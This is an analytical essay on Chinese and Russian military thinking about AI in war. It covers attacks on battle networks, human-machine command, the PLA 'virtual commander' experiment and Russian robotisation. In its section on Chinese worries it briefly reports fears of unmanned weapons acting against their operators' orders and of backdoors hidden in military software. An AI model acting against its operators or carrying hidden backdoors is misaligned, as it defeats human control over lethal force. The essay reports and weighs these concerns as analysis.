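An operation system (作战体系) is the linked set of sensors, networks, command posts and weapons through which a force fights. American officers would call it a battle network. Chinese theorists see informatised war as a contest between two such systems. A side can win by striking the points on which the enemy's system depends and interrupting the information passing between them, even while most of the enemy's weapons are still intact. It can do this with missiles, jamming, hacking and psychological pressure on the people in the command posts. Analysts writing in English often call this approach system destruction warfare, a term Jeffrey Engstrom of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used in the title of a 2018 study.

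Jia and Wang distinguish three kinds of key node: equipment that collects and transmits information, command centres, and major weapons platforms. An aircraft carrier or a large base serves as all three, which makes it an especially valuable target. Once too few of these nodes survive, the remaining units no longer form a network and cannot fight as a system.

In a simple example, a defender protects a coast with two radars, one command post and 20 missile launchers that have no radar of their own. The attacker has six missiles that will get through. If he fires them at the launchers, 14 survive and the defence keeps 70 per cent of its firepower. If he fires two at each radar and two at the command post, all 20 launchers survive, but their crews do not know where to aim. Jamming the links between the radars and the command post would have the same effect while it lasted.

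AI could make a force less vulnerable to this kind of attack. Suppose the defender replaces the radars, command post and launchers with 20 armed drones, each with its own small sensor and enough software to share targets with the rest. No drone depends on any other to keep working, so if six missiles destroy six drones, the other 14 carry on. Jia and Wang expect AI to move forces towards this kind of structure, at least for individual battles and campaigns. The attacker would then need to find a different weakness, such as the software all 20 drones share or the officers who direct them.

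### Six assumptions in Chinese writing

Puranen and Kukkola, two Finnish researchers, looked for the assumptions about AI that underlie Chinese theory. They collected material from January 2014 to October 2024, including books, articles from the academic database CNKI and websites that republish scholarly texts. They also included shorter commentaries from military magazines and newspapers, especially the PLA's daily. They marked references to AI technologies in each text, sorted the passages into themes, and combined the themes into what they call core assumptions. They analysed Russian texts from the same years in the same way.

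This method can identify recurring ideas, but it cannot show how widely officers hold them. The article does not give the total number of texts or the number that support each assumption. People who publish on the future of war are also likely to be more enthusiastic about it than the average brigade commander. The six assumptions are therefore best read as a summary of published military thought.

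**Unmanned forces will do more of the fighting.** Chinese authors trace this trend to American drones in Afghanistan and Iraq. They expect robots to be cheaper than crewed weapons because they need no pressurised cockpit, and deadlier because they tolerate extreme acceleration and feel no fear or fatigue. Jia and Wang add that training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs between 3 and 11 million dollars, while software can be copied without that expense. They cite an American air-combat program that ran on a 35-dollar computer, but caution that an unmanned aircraft still needs an engine, controls and weapons. One Chinese author forecast in 2023 that 60 per cent of American forces would be unmanned by 2030, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether a small quadcopter counts the same as a bomber.

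**AI will be used throughout the operation system.** Modern sensors and communications produce more data than any staff can read. Chinese writers expect software to analyse the data and help plan operations. Commanders would choose among its plans, much as in the American scheme of human command and machine control. Many authors expect a closer partnership between humans and machines, which they call hybrid intelligence. Puranen and Kukkola think this system strongly resembles CJADC2, the Pentagon's joint network, and that the PLA is building an equivalent.

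**Units will become smaller and more changeable.** Commanders would use temporary groups of people and small machines instead of expensive ships and aircraft, with the people increasingly in the rear. This resembles mosaic warfare. Jia and Wang argue for greater numbers using Lanchester's square law, a 1916 formula that calculates a force's strength by multiplying the effectiveness of each unit by the square of the number of units. If 100 drones meet ten fighters, each fighter has to be 100 times as effective as a drone for the sides to be equal (100² ÷ 10² = 100). The law assumes that every unit can find and shoot at every enemy, which is rarely true over a large area. Jia and Wang also overstate the effect of numbers by calling the growth in strength exponential, when it is quadratic.

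**Each side will fight for "supremacy of intelligence" (制智权).** Intelligence here means the ability to think, not espionage. In Chinese theory, every form of war has something a side must dominate: firepower and manoeuvre in mechanised war, information in informatised war, and intelligence in the next. A side will still need to know more than its enemy, but it will also have to complete its OODA loop faster and disrupt the enemy's, using better algorithms, better data and attacks on the judgement of enemy commanders. Those attacks belong to what Chinese authors call the cognitive domain, which mainly targets top decision-makers but also includes propaganda aimed at a whole population.

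**War will go on below the threshold of fighting.** Economic pressure, cyber attacks and psychological operations could wear down an opponent's will before anyone fires a shot, which would blur the line between war and peace. Chinese writers increasingly discuss this as hybrid warfare. Robots may also affect the threshold. Pang Hongliang of the PLA's National Defence University expects them to make the use of force less costly.

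**China can leap past the United States.** If AI changes the nature of military power, an American lead in older weapons will count for less. Many Chinese scholars, and possibly the PLA leadership, believe that the first country to master intelligentised war could challenge American dominance even if it had converted only a small share of its forces. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed science and technology for the Central Military Commission, compared the opportunity to overtaking on a bend. Kania traces the PLA's urgency to its failure to keep up with information technology, which left its officers afraid of falling another generation behind. They have some reason to worry, since Chinese analysts generally regard the United States as the front-runner in intelligentised warfare.

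The theory of stages has its most practical effect in supporting the hope of a leap. If a new form of war is coming that will devalue its rival's lead, a country that is behind in informatised war has a reason to invest heavily in AI. But if AI mainly improves informatised forces, the country with the best networks, data and weapons stands to gain most.

### Three phases and a "battlefield singularity"

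A 2021 book by Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, summarised by Puranen and Kukkola, gives one of the more specific timetables for intelligentised warfare. In the "germinating phase", which is under way and peaks by 2030, AI handles routine tasks such as analysing intelligence. In the "developed phase", which arrives around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms fight increasingly outside their commanders' control loop. In the "mature phase", at an unspecified distant date, artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) takes charge of entire formations and decides for itself how to design and conduct operations.

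Only the mature phase meets the strict American definition of hyperwar, and Hu and Sun give no date for it. The timetable is their own, not the PLA's. They wrote before the rapid progress of large language models, and that progress makes the 2050s look too late for small autonomous swarms. The order of their phases is still informative, with office work first, small groups of weapons next and the command of large forces last.

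Kania found in 2017 that some PLA thinkers foresaw a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), when people could no longer keep up. Machines would then do most of the fighting, while people worked as planners, administrators and commanders. Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's report, later connected this idea with hyperwar.

Kania's sources expected commanders to leave the loop for individual combat decisions but to keep ultimate authority, with a human *on* the loop. She cautioned that the PLA had no agreed theory of AI in war and was still speculating and running early experiments. In December 2025, scholars from two PLA institutions went further in the army newspaper, where, according to Hope, they described decision-making as "even evolving toward a 'human-out-of-the-loop' model". This suggests the idea has lasted, though the article does not make it official doctrine.

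### The case against a new stage

Jia and Wang think it is a mistake to talk of a new form of warfare. They accept that AI will make forces faster and more effective. They note that an AI system beat a skilled American fighter pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight in 2020, and they think such systems could take part in combat decisions or even lead them. But they describe AI as an "enabler" (赋能器) that improves the informatised operation system without replacing it. They call the result "informatised plus specialised intelligence". In a footnote, they mention the American idea of "hyperwar" as 极速战, "extreme-speed war".

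They also argue that gunpowder, the engine and the computer each brought a new form of warfare because each opened a whole branch of technology. AI, in their view, is a subset of information technology, and it runs on the sensors, networks and weapons that informatised forces already have. Some PLA officers have described intelligentisation similarly. Kania reports that Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatisation department, treated it as the third step of China's "information revolution", after digitalisation and networking. A defender of the new stage could answer that networks also ran on older technology, and that the form of warfare changes when AI alters how forces organise and decide.

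Jia and Wang also object to the evidence. Much of the PLA's early excitement came from AlphaGo, and they criticise a 2016 article in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* whose author concluded from the program's victory that computers could imitate human intuition and inspiration. They argue that AI does well at tasks with clear rules, such as playing Go or recognising an object in an image, but that a quarrel between great powers has no agreed rules and many of its causes do not reduce to data. This part of their case has weakened since 2020, because newer systems can handle loosely defined tasks such as writing software or summarising many reports. Jia and Wang allowed that AI might advance suddenly and urged other scholars to keep an open mind.

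Jia and Wang's argument from physics has held up better. A drone small enough to be cheap cannot carry much fuel or a powerful radar, so a great power will still need airfields, aircraft carriers and large land-based radars, however capable its swarms become. These remain key nodes, and swarms make them easier to attack. Jia and Wang expect war to remain a contest between operation systems for the foreseeable future, with more dangerous weapons on both sides.

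The two accounts differ less in the near term than their labels suggest. Hu and Sun expect that until about 2030 AI will take over routine tasks such as intelligence analysis, which fits Jia and Wang's description of informatised war with specialised intelligence. The accounts differ more once machines begin to direct operations. Such a large change in how people, weapons and organisation fit together might justify a new name under Jia and Wang's own definition of a form of war.

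## Who decides in China's plans for intelligentised war?

Most Chinese military writers expect people to stay in command of an intelligentised war while software makes many of the decisions below them. They disagree about how far down the chain of command human control should reach, and a few expect human control to disappear. Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020 and found human-machine teaming in 34 of them, but no settled PLA position on who controls what. Textbooks are a better guide than articles to what officers learn. Mayer (2025) writes in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* from China's National Defence University presents collaboration between people and machines as a way to gain a decision-making advantage.

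### Sharing a decision with a machine

The commander sets an aim and some limits, software drafts plans and tests them in simulation, and the commander then chooses one and adjusts it. Analysts writing in English call this human-machine collaborative decision making. Chinese authors have not agreed on a name. Iida found several, including 人机共同决策 (joint human-machine decision making) and 人机混合决定 (mixed human-machine decisions). In Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, Kevin Pollpeter says that much PLA writing treats AI as a sort of chief of staff.

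Suppose a commander has to seize a port within 48 hours and can lose no more than two ships. He enters these conditions, and the software drafts 500 plans, runs each one 1,000 times against a simulated enemy and shows him the best three. One succeeds in 85 per cent of the runs but uses up nearly all his missiles. Another succeeds in 75 per cent and leaves him half of them for the next battle. He picks the plan that saves missiles. He then asks for a later landing, and the software runs the simulation again.

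The commander has made an important choice between a better chance at the port and a reserve for later. But, as in the American scheme for mosaic warfare, he has to trust that the software was right to leave out the other plans. All 500,000 simulated battles also rely on the same model of the enemy. If enemy reinforcements take twelve hours to arrive in the model but six in reality, all three plans are worse than they look, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

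Some writers want the software to keep advising once the fighting starts. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews about 370 articles on military theory from the PLA's newspaper in 2023. Several of the writers expect AI to estimate whether a commander's chosen action will succeed, suggest changes to risky steps and recommend moving units as the battle develops. Others foresee three phases. AI would first improve human judgement, for example by finding past battles that resemble the present one. It would then draft entire operational plans from the commander's guidance, and finally dominate decisions from planning through to combat.

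One argument for expecting that last phase is that AI has outscored most human candidates in the American bar exam and a biology olympiad, so it may also surpass most commanders. These results are weak evidence about war, since exams have correct answers and nobody tries to deceive the candidates.

In a January 2025 article quoted in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), Gao Kai and Chen Liang describe how strikes might work through "order dispatch" (订单派单). Both are from an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan. A headquarters would issue a list of targets in real time, rather than deciding in advance which aircraft or battery will attack each one. Software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do and assign the strikes, much as a ride-hailing app matches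 drivers to passengers. Officers would still choose what to attack if they compile the list, but software would decide nearly everything after that.

Hybrid intelligence is the more ambitious idea that commander and AI form one decision-making whole. In January 2020 Xu Chunlei and two co-authors described a future "command brain" (指挥大脑). They wrote that present command systems are tools outside the commander's brain, while the new one would be an extension of it. Li Minghai of the National Defence University says people contribute creativity, flexibility and initiative to this combination, while machines are fast and precise and do not tire.

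Such a partnership between person and machine outperforms either alone only if they make different mistakes and the person can spot the machine's. It also makes responsibility harder to assign than when a commander chooses from a list and can say which choice was his. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued in 2024 that users of an AI model need clear rules on who is accountable, because the model cannot take responsibility for its actions.

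### Which decisions stay with people

In April 2019, Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences proposed one of the clearer divisions of authority. In Iida's summary, AI's role shrinks as decisions grow in scale.

| Level of war | What AI would do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical: single fights | Play the central role, with command authority in air, missile and network defence | Direct command where the case is politically sensitive, has special aims or takes place in complex conditions |
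| Campaign: linked operations | Take over part of the planning, the choice of targets and the allocation of tasks and resources | The remaining part of those decisions |
| Strategic: the war as a whole | Assist | Decisions on personnel, on when to start and stop fighting, and on weapons that can kill large numbers, with the final say throughout |

The tactical row resembles the exception the Pentagon's Robert Work made in 2016 for events too fast for people to respond to. The exception for politically sensitive cases could be very wide in a war over Taiwan, because almost any engagement with an American ship would qualify.

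Some Chinese authors are stricter than Yuan. One wants commanders at every level to make decisions personally, and says that giving machines total autonomy would be a disaster for humanity. Dong Wei and Gao Kai, writing in 2019, are more permissive. They want people to deploy forces, choose targets, assign missions and define success. The weapons would then scout, strike and assess the damage on their own.

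Authors who expect people to stay in charge often cite the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. They also argue that war is ultimately an attempt to influence other people, and that machines cannot match human ingenuity. A minority think future war will be too fast and complicated for people to stay in charge. They expect machines, which now support human decisions, to one day make the decisions themselves with people in a supporting role.

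The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same January 2019 article by Li Minghai for both the claim that machines cannot replace human creativity and the prediction that AI will take people out of the loop. Li assigns high-level decisions to people for now, but thinks neural networks might eventually make strategic decisions without them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The teaching that people are the decisive factor in war does little to settle it, because the designer of a fully autonomous force could still claim that people decided the war.

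### From the front line to the rear

Li Fenglei, who works for a state missile manufacturer, and his co-authors call the coming form of combat "machine-led warfare". They wrote in 2018 that people would withdraw to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns, while machines would do most of the tactical fighting at the front. Other authors describe soldiers and unmanned forces as changing from master and servant into partners.

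In this view, people do their most important work before the battle. Many of the articles in Takagi's survey are based on the idea that first-class armies design wars while second-class ones respond to them. Designing a war means looking for an enemy's weaknesses and preparing a kind of fight that exploits them. For an autonomous force, that would include choosing the data and writing the rules that determine what its weapons will attack.

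The PLA has traditionally regarded its soldiers' political conviction and strength of will as advantages over potential enemies. Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that if autonomous machines do the fighting, these qualities will matter less and the skill of the engineers will matter more.

### The Party's army and the "five incapables"

The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, not a national army in the usual sense. Political commissars share authority with commanders. Pollpeter told Breaking Defense that the commissars' role has, if anything, grown under Xi Jinping. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that the need for loyalty to the Party dominates Chinese defence policy and permeates the PLA's culture.

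The Party thus has a reason to keep humans in charge of strategic decisions however reliable AI becomes, because it reserves for its own leaders the power to order troops into action.

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found no PLA research specifically on how to make military AI politically reliable. Civilian authorities, by contrast, have issued several sets of rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for output that defames the PLA. Military researchers may assume that any system they adopt will already meet the Party's requirements, but Wang and colleagues could not confirm this.

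The Party has doubts about its officers too. In a self-criticism known as the "five incapables", the PLA says some of them cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. American-style mission command depends on nearly all of these abilities.

AI could give a weak officer good advice, or it could bypass him by sending the information to headquarters for someone senior to decide. Both ideas are plausible, but they come more from foreign analysts than from PLA authors. None of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied proposed AI as a cure for the five incapables, and Wang and colleagues treat this as a possible future use that deserves watching. Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, predicts more generally that the PLA will use new technology differently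 from the United States because its strategic culture and organisation differ.

### Central control or authority at the front

Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, sees a coherent case for giving a theatre commander more control. AI can process reports from across a war zone, so one headquarters can coordinate missiles, aircraft and cyber attacks launched from thousands of kilometres apart. Such a system can be very lethal when everything works. It would also suit leaders who do not trust their subordinates.

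Control from a central headquarters is vulnerable to the kind of attack on operation systems that the PLA's own theory describes. An enemy who cannot reach a buried headquarters in mainland China can still cut its links to the ships and aircraft it controls. Dean Cheng, a China specialist at the US Institute of Peace, adds that hackers could alter some messages so that officers stop trusting the rest. Kaushal therefore expects more decisions to move towards the front. With planning software, a small command post could coordinate an operation that now needs a large and conspicuous staff.

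Whether a unit does better under headquarters or under its own officer depends heavily on how good the officer is, as an invented example shows. Suppose headquarters picks the right response 90 per cent of the time, but jamming lets only 60 per cent of its orders through, and a unit without orders does nothing. The unit then responds correctly in 54 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.6). An officer on the spot who decided everything himself and was right 40 per cent of the time would do worse. If a portable planning program raised his success rate to 70 per cent, he would do better than the unit does under headquarters.

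The best arrangement is for the officer to obey headquarters when the link works and to decide when it fails. The total is then 70 per cent (54 + 0.4 × 40) for an officer without the program and 82 per cent (54 + 0.4 × 70) for one with it. So delegation helps even with a mediocre officer, as long as a wrong move is no worse than no move. Party leaders who worry that a lieutenant might start a war by firing on the wrong ship would not accept that condition.

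Some PLA authors do want authority to move to lower levels of command. Pollpeter says that in writing on informatisation they strongly favour pushing it to the lowest levels, though he doubts this will happen in practice. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND sees a similar wish in some PLA writing on AI and other new technology, but thinks it is too early to tell whether the leadership is listening.

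Cheng objects to the assumption that an authoritarian state cannot innovate, citing Nazi Germany's rockets, assault rifles and Blitzkrieg. The rockets and rifles show only that a dictatorship can invent weapons. The Blitzkrieg is more relevant to command, because German field commanders had considerable freedom in how they carried out their orders. This suggests that a dictatorship can delegate, though it is not evidence that China will do so.

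The Chinese texts can be ambiguous. Dong Jianmin argued in 2019 that the vertical chain of command from headquarters to field units would no longer be viable because the human brain cannot keep up with so much changing information. He proposed a decision support system for commanders, although his claim about the chain of command sounds like a call to give junior officers more freedom. Li Minghai's "cloud brain" would connect widely dispersed units and reconfigure itself after a cyber attack. It would be harder to destroy than a single headquarters, but it would still give one system the central role in command.

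The Party could also keep tight control of its officers while giving its weapons more freedom. Several authors in Takagi's survey want swarms that organise themselves without central direction, like a flock of birds. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*, Chen writes that forward units such as drones and robotic dogs are getting more freedom to move and fire, while people keep command authority at headquarters. On that model, some authority passes from senior officers directly to machines, bypassing junior officers.

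### What worries Chinese authors about AI

PLA authors often write about how military AI could fail. In March 2025 Hu Jianxin warned in the PLA's newspaper about "AI hallucinations", the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. Yuan and Zhao (2024) worried about "information cocoons", in which officers see only the information and explanations their software presents. The commander attacking the port was in such a cocoon, since he saw only three of 500 plans.

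As early as 2020, Luo Fengqi wrote that systems trained on large amounts of data are hard to interpret and extremely vulnerable to attack. Wang and colleagues report a related fear that AI will make errors so unlike human ones that officers won't think to look for them.

Enemies could also cause errors deliberately. Zeng and Li (2024) expect AI to change the fog of war rather than remove it, because each side can feed the other's software fake signals, maps and videos. Other authors worry about hidden backdoors in the software or attacks on the computing centres and power stations it depends on. The PLA practises deception too. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in which one side appeared to destroy the other's artillery but had fallen into a trap.

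A shortage of data makes these problems harder to solve. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979 and has little real information on complex air combat or underwater operations to train AI on. Intercepted messages and reconnaissance images don't come labelled with what they show, and some are enemy deceptions. Researchers propose to collect more data in exercises and fill the gaps with simulated data, but a simulation can include only the enemy behaviour that its designers thought of.

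The evidence on how much Chinese authors fear losing control of AI varies by source. Takagi found newspaper articles from 2023 warning that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' orders or strike first by mistake, and that fighting might move too fast for political leaders to contain. Some of the writers wanted a human in the loop. Wang and colleagues found little on uncontrolled AI or escalation in publications from the following 19 months.

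The two reviews covered different years and different kinds of writing. Takagi read newspaper essays on military theory, while Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals, which mostly deal with making weapons better at finding, tracking and hitting targets. Chinese officers seem to raise fears in the press that military engineers seldom study in public. The engineers may be discussing these fears in classified journals or leaving them to civilian experts.

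The Chinese government says publicly that people must remain in charge. On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against giving AI too much influence over decisions in war and giving algorithms power over life and death. He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of commercial AI and its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. His answer fits the view of most PLA authors, but he was also criticising the United States, and he did not say which decisions in the PLA a person must make.

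### The "AI commander" experiment

The PLA's wish to keep people in charge led to an odd experiment in 2024, when a team under senior engineer Jia Chenxing reported building a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. The virtual commander leads large computer war games involving all branches of the PLA and, according to Chen, has supreme command within them.

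The team wanted to improve the simulations that planners use to look for weaknesses in a plan. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* quotes the researchers as saying that existing simulations gave poor results because they had nobody in command at the joint level. To run a campaign hundreds of times, planners need something that reacts to each surprise as a senior officer would. Software can do this more easily than a general, who has other duties.

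The designers therefore tried to make the program resemble a human commander rather than surpass one. They modelled it on the experience, thinking and personality of military leaders, including their flaws. The news site ForkLog reports that they also limited the size of its knowledge base so that it forgets things. This makes sense for a stand-in, since a program with perfect memory would be a poor guide to how a human commander might handle the same battle.

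The team confined the program to the laboratory, where people do not interfere with its decisions. Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun". Only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA.

The experiment does not show that the PLA intends to give an AI real command, or that the program could do the job. Winning a war game would show only that the program can handle the game's rules and data, and the press accounts give no results comparing it with human commanders. Imitating a general's personality is also a different task from advising him well.

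These accounts warrant some caution because they depend largely on Chen's report of one research paper. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined a different story in the same newspaper, about PLA researchers and commercial language models. It found that the supposed experiment consisted of typing prompts into the models and recording the answers. Jia's team may have done far more than that, but a paper describing a virtual commander is still weak evidence of how well the commander works.

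## What does Russia mean by the intellectualisation and robotisation of war?

Russian military writers use two words for what AI will do to war. Intellectualisation (интеллектуализация) means adding machine-learning software to the computer systems commanders use to direct their forces. Robotisation (роботизация) means filling the battlefield with unmanned machines that need less and less human control. Both continue projects that Soviet officers began decades ago, and neither word names a new stage of war, unlike China's "intelligentised warfare". Russian theorists still use Soviet concepts to assess the value of AI.

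### Cybernetics and the military-technical revolution

Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, is the study of control through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Officers in a headquarters do something similar when they receive reports, compare them with the plan, send out orders and wait for news of the result, so a computer might take over part of their work.

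Soviet ideologists at first condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, but the armed forces needed computers for missiles and air defence. The condemnation faded after Stalin died in 1953, and in 1955 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, co-wrote an influential defence of cybernetics. In 1959 he proposed a national network of military computers that would also help run the civilian economy. The leadership rejected the plan and Kitov lost his post. The armed forces later built separate automated control systems (ASU), which plan and direct forces by fixed rules.

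Soviet theorists, like Chinese ones today, explained changes in war by changes in technology and production. According to Puranen and Kukkola, they counted three modern "military-technical revolutions", from mechanisation, nuclear weapons and information technology. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 until he lost the job in September 1984, is the officer most closely associated with the third. He had watched the United States combine airborne radar with precision missiles. In May 1984 he told the army newspaper that such systems could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction.

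For a time, these Soviet ideas had more influence in Washington than in Moscow. In *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, McDermott (2021) recounts how they became known as the revolution in military affairs. American planners took them up after the Gulf War of 1991. In the 2000s Russian theorists borrowed them back in their American form, writing about network-centric warfare and "non-contact" warfare, in which one side destroys the other from a distance.

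### From detection to strike

The central idea of Ogarkov's generation was the reconnaissance-strike complex (разведывательно-ударный комплекс), which would join sensors, a command post and long-range missiles so tightly that they worked as a single weapon. A smaller version for artillery is called the reconnaissance-fire complex.

Suppose a column of enemy tanks is driving towards the front at 20 km/h, and the nearest suitable missile battery is 240 km away. The times below are invented.

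1. An aircraft with a long-range radar detects moving vehicles and transmits their position and speed to the command post (1 minute).
2. A computer there compares the report with others and identifies the vehicles as tanks, not supply lorries (2 minutes).
3. The computer ranks the column against other targets and finds a battery with the right warhead in range (1 minute).
4. An officer checks the proposal and orders the strike (2 minutes).
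5. The battery's crew enter the place where the column should be when the missile arrives, and fire (2 minutes).
6. The missile flies at an average of 1 km per second and releases small bombs that home in on the tanks (4 minutes).

The radar crew then check how many vehicles are still moving, and the process repeats if necessary. The whole sequence takes 12 minutes, during which the column travels 4 km. If staff officers passed the same information by telephone and took three hours, the column would travel 60 km.

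AI would help most with identifying the tanks and matching them to a battery. If software cut everything before the officer's decision to a few seconds, the sequence would take about eight minutes. The missile's flight takes half of that time, and no software in the command post can shorten it. An armed drone already circling above the road would save much more time, because it is both the sensor and the weapon.

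### Learning software for commanders

Puranen and Kukkola read Russian military and foreign-policy journals in the same way as their Chinese texts and find seven core assumptions about AI. Russian authors assume that AI will intellectualise command, put robots on the battlefield, favour asymmetric methods, make information superiority decisive, change the quality of military power and disturb nuclear deterrence. They also assume that a great power needs its own AI technology.

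Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general who heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, distinguishes automation from intellectualisation in an article in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's main journal. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews the article. Burenok complains that Russian journalists and military writers call almost any programmed device AI. An automated system follows prewritten rules. An intelligent one, by his definition, can make decisions with incomplete information in a changing situation and improve its own software when it meets a case the rules do not cover.

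An automated air-defence computer, for example, might hold a table of known aircraft with a response to each. If the enemy sends a new type of drone, the computer finds no match and can't suggest a response. A system trained on thousands of radar tracks could detect that the new drone flies much like an older one and suggest treating it the same way. It could also be wrong, and its operators would find it harder to work out why than they would with a table.

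Russia has much more experience with the older kind. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, gives Soviet examples such as the Granit anti-ship missile and the Don-2N radar near Moscow, which automatically detects nuclear warheads and passes the data to interceptor missiles. Burenok expects weapons to remain easier to automate than the command of troops, because a weapon has a narrow task, while commanders face combat situations that are never quite the same. In 2021 he thought automation could help commanders only by preparing the information they use to make decisions.

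Burenok also lists five problems that designers everywhere had yet to solve. They needed better ways to turn political and military knowledge into usable data, model human reasoning, plan combat using many sources at once, and let a system learn while in use. They also had to let an officer talk to the machine in ordinary language, even when lives were at risk. Large language models have since made such conversation possible, but a fluent answer can still rest on an unsound plan.

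Other Russian authors are more hopeful. They write of a "unified information space" that would give commanders at all levels more reliable and more current information. They would also use AI to forecast threats and plan which weapons to buy. Puranen and Kukkola find this link with procurement less often in Chinese texts. In practice, according to Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, AI may have spread in particular tasks, but the automation of whole command processes was still theoretical.

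### Robots on the battlefield

Russian officials usually use the term "robotic complexes for military purposes" for vehicles, aircraft and vessels with varying degrees of autonomy. The Defence Ministry began pursuing them before it had much policy on AI in general. In 2014 Russia adopted two concepts for developing and using military robots, one to 2025 and the other to 2030. *Chinese and Russian Military Artificial Intelligence* (Bhardwaj, 2024) reports that annual conferences on the robotisation of the armed forces began in 2016.

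Russian theorists expect robots to scout, fight and carry supplies on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Unlike older machines, these would be able to choose a target, act against it independently and cooperate in swarms. They expect lower casualties, and hope to save money by replacing expensive crewed equipment and the specialists who operate it. Chinese writers make almost the same case.

Russian military writers are fairly cautious about when autonomous combat robots will arrive. Articles from 2021 and 2023 put the robots 10 to 15 years away, between 2031 and 2038. These writers usually dismiss the idea of a humanoid "terminator". Since the early 2020s, Russian military scholars have also discussed the ethical and legal risks of using AI in combat.

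### AI as a multiplier

Russian planners compare two sides by calculating the correlation of forces (соотношение сил). In its broad Soviet sense, the term covered economics, politics and morale as well as armies, but the military calculation is narrower. For each side, planners give each type of weapon a score relative to a standard weapon, multiply the score by the number of those weapons that side has, and add up the results. They then divide one side's total by the other's.

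Suppose one army has 120 standard tanks, each with a score of 1, and its opponent has 80 better tanks, each with a score of 1.2. The totals are 120 and 96, so the larger army leads by 1.25 to 1. The smaller army then acquires software that finds targets faster, and planners decide that this makes its tanks 1.5 times as effective. Its total rises to 144 (96 × 1.5), which puts it ahead with the same 80 tanks.

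Puranen and Kukkola write that Russian authors treat AI as a disproportionate factor, one that could cancel an enemy's strength for a fairly small investment. That would suit a country that cannot match NATO weapon for weapon. Zysk reports that the Russian authorities admit symmetrical competition would take a long time and hope breakthrough technologies will bring quicker gains. However, Russian theorists seldom call AI an "asymmetric response" outright, and the label comes more from Western scholars.

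A multiplier gives an army an advantage only while the other side lacks it. If both armies in the example install equally good software, both totals rise by half and the larger army leads by 1.25 to 1 again. A weaker side therefore gains more from attacking something its opponent depends on more. If both sides lose their networks, the side that planned its whole campaign around them loses more. This fits the finding of the British think tank Chatham House (2021) that Russia favours AI that can disable an enemy's command and communications.

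The boldest numerical claim in this literature is that AI might make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. Puranen and Kukkola trace it to two articles in *Military Thought*: a 2021 article by Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, and a 2023 article on strike aircraft in future wars by Oleg Ermolin and two co-authors. Puranen and Kukkola report no test, formula or definition of effectiveness behind the figure, so it is best treated as an assertion.

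If effectiveness means the share of shots that hit, a fifteenfold gain is possible only for a weapon that now hits no more than about 6.7 per cent of the time (100 ÷ 15). The claim is more plausible if it refers to the cost of destroying a target, since a cheap guided drone can replace many unguided shells.

The range is also too wide to plan with. If a force of 100 weapons faced 800 similar ones, it would count as 500 at the low end and be badly outmatched. At the high end it would count as 1,500 and have almost a two-to-one advantage. Large round multipliers are common in Russian arguments for new technology. Ogarkov promised a factor of ten, and in 2022 German Gref, head of the state-owned bank Sberbank, said that AI improves speed, quality and economic efficiency five to seven times.

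Some Russian authors think AI will turn military power into something new rather than multiply it, by changing air defence, electronic warfare and command at once and by moving conflict into areas where armed violence matters less. This assumption is older than the technology that now supports it. Puranen and Kukkola's sources for it include a 2001 book whose authors hoped AI would shorten wars and allow non-contact warfare.

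### Information, deterrence and sovereignty

According to Russian theorists, a side first gains information superiority by understanding the situation better, deciding sooner and misleading its opponent. This lets it control the air, which frees its ground forces to deal with any remaining resistance. The contest for information begins in peacetime and includes the economy and public mood. AI matters at every stage, from analysing satellite images to producing propaganda.

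*Russia and China Look at the Future of War* (2023), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, describes a related Russian idea called "superiority of management". A commander who has it decides better and faster than his enemy and influences the enemy's choices to suit the Russian plan. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine cast doubt on the theory. Washington published intelligence about the preparations beforehand, and ISW takes the military failures that followed as a sign that Russian doctrine relied too much on information warfare.

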